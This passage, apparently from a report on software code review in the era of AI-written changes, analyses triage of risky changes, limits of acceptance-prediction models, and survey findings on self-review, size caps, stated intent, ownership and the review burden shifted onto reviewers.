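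The earlier assumptions show when triage would help. Suppose people catch 20% of serious defects if they skim every change, and 40% if they read only the risky ones. Without an AI reviewer, skimming leaves 8 of 10 defects. If *L* of the 10 are in changes that the team has wrongly marked as low-risk, triage leaves:

*L* + 0.6 × (10 − *L*) = 6 + 0.4*L*

If one defect is in the low-risk group, 6.4 remain. Triage works better than skimming as long as fewer than half of the serious defects are in changes nobody reads. A team can check this by carefully reviewing a random sample of its low-risk changes.

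Automatic predictions are a poor substitute for that check. Pansuriya and colleagues achieved an F1 score above 0.95 in predicting whether projects would accept a pull request, using only information available when it was opened. But if projects accepted 90% of pull requests, a program that always predicted acceptance would also score about 0.95. Acceptance also doesn't mean a change is safe, since reviewers accept some changes with serious defects. The researchers recommend such models only as advice.

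The part of the code a change touches is a better guide to its risk than how the change looks. The one-line authentication change at Anthropic would have seemed low-risk because it was small. A rule that sends any change in the login or payment code to a person who knows that code would have caught it, without anyone having to predict the change's risk.

The case for universal review is stronger for Debian than for Ana's news site. Debian's code runs on computers the project doesn't control, so the project can't simply withdraw a bad release, whereas the news site can restore yesterday's version in minutes. Human review is also harder to give up for StrongDM's product, because the company may be unable to undo the harm from a security failure, however quickly it repairs the code.

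### Limits on what enters review

Teams can also make delegation safer by requiring more from authors before a review starts. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, developers at Microsoft ranked self-review as the most helpful change to how they work, but that ranking favours steps that many teams have tried. The last column below adjusts for this by dividing the share who chose a step as one of the two most helpful by the share who had used it or seen it used. The result is approximate and assumes that people chose only from steps they had seen.

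| Step | Used or seen | Among the two most helpful | Chosen by those who had seen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author reviews the code before submitting it | 41% | 27% | About 66% |
| Author explains the intent and main decisions | 36% | 26% | About 72% |
| Team blocks changes over a certain size or complexity | 18% | 11% | About 61% |
| Author says how AI was used and what she understands | 18% | 10% | About 56% |

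By this measure, size caps come close to self-review. They rank low overall mainly because few teams have them. However, all of these figures are opinions, and when researchers tested splitting a change into parts, reviewers did not find more defects. A cap makes a change easier to read, but it doesn't provide a specification if one is missing.

An author who knows what she wants can help reviewers by stating the intent of a change. But an agent can easily write a fluent description that explains nothing. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 64.9% of respondents said a vague or generic AI-written description made them more likely to postpone or skip a review. That was the most common reason, ahead of very large changes and missing tests, at 51.0% each.

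Self-review and named ownership are both meant to ensure that a person understands the result. Self-review does this before the merge, if the author reads the code instead of just asking the agent whether it is correct. Ownership matters after the merge, when something breaks and someone has to fix it. Before reviewing an AI-written change, 41.8% of respondents wanted evidence that a known person would maintain it, and 32.2% looked for an explicit statement of ownership. Such a statement is easy to write, so a team should also make sure that the owner has time to maintain the code.

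These requirements move work from reviewers back to authors. One respondent said that a change that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour" felt unfair and unsustainable. Of the 128 people who gave usable answers about unequal effort, 43.0% described strain or frustration at doing checks that the author had skipped. The researchers call the work passed to reviewers "reviewability debt".

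The survey has the same lead author, number of respondents and number of countries as *Plausible Is Not Enough*, so the two papers probably report on the same people and shouldn't count as independent evidence. The complaints show that reviewers feel other people save time by leaving them more work, but the survey didn't measure how much time anyone spent working.

Stricter entry rules mainly burden newcomers to open-source projects. Respondents seldom wanted to shut them out. If a newcomer submitted a careless-looking AI-written change, 55.6% would ask her to show that she understood it, while 12.6% would close a change that looked like unedited AI output. They gave much more weight to how she responded to comments than to her GitHub profile. This seems a fair test because a newcomer can pass it without a reputation, but someone still has to spend time asking the questions.

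A third of the respondents who proposed new rules wanted the evidence to match the type of change. For AI-written changes to a database, one suggested requiring the size of a sample table, the database's plan for running the query, and a note on how to reverse the change. A team can ask for a note like this on any task, and an author who can't write one learns before the merge that errors in the change may be hard to undo.
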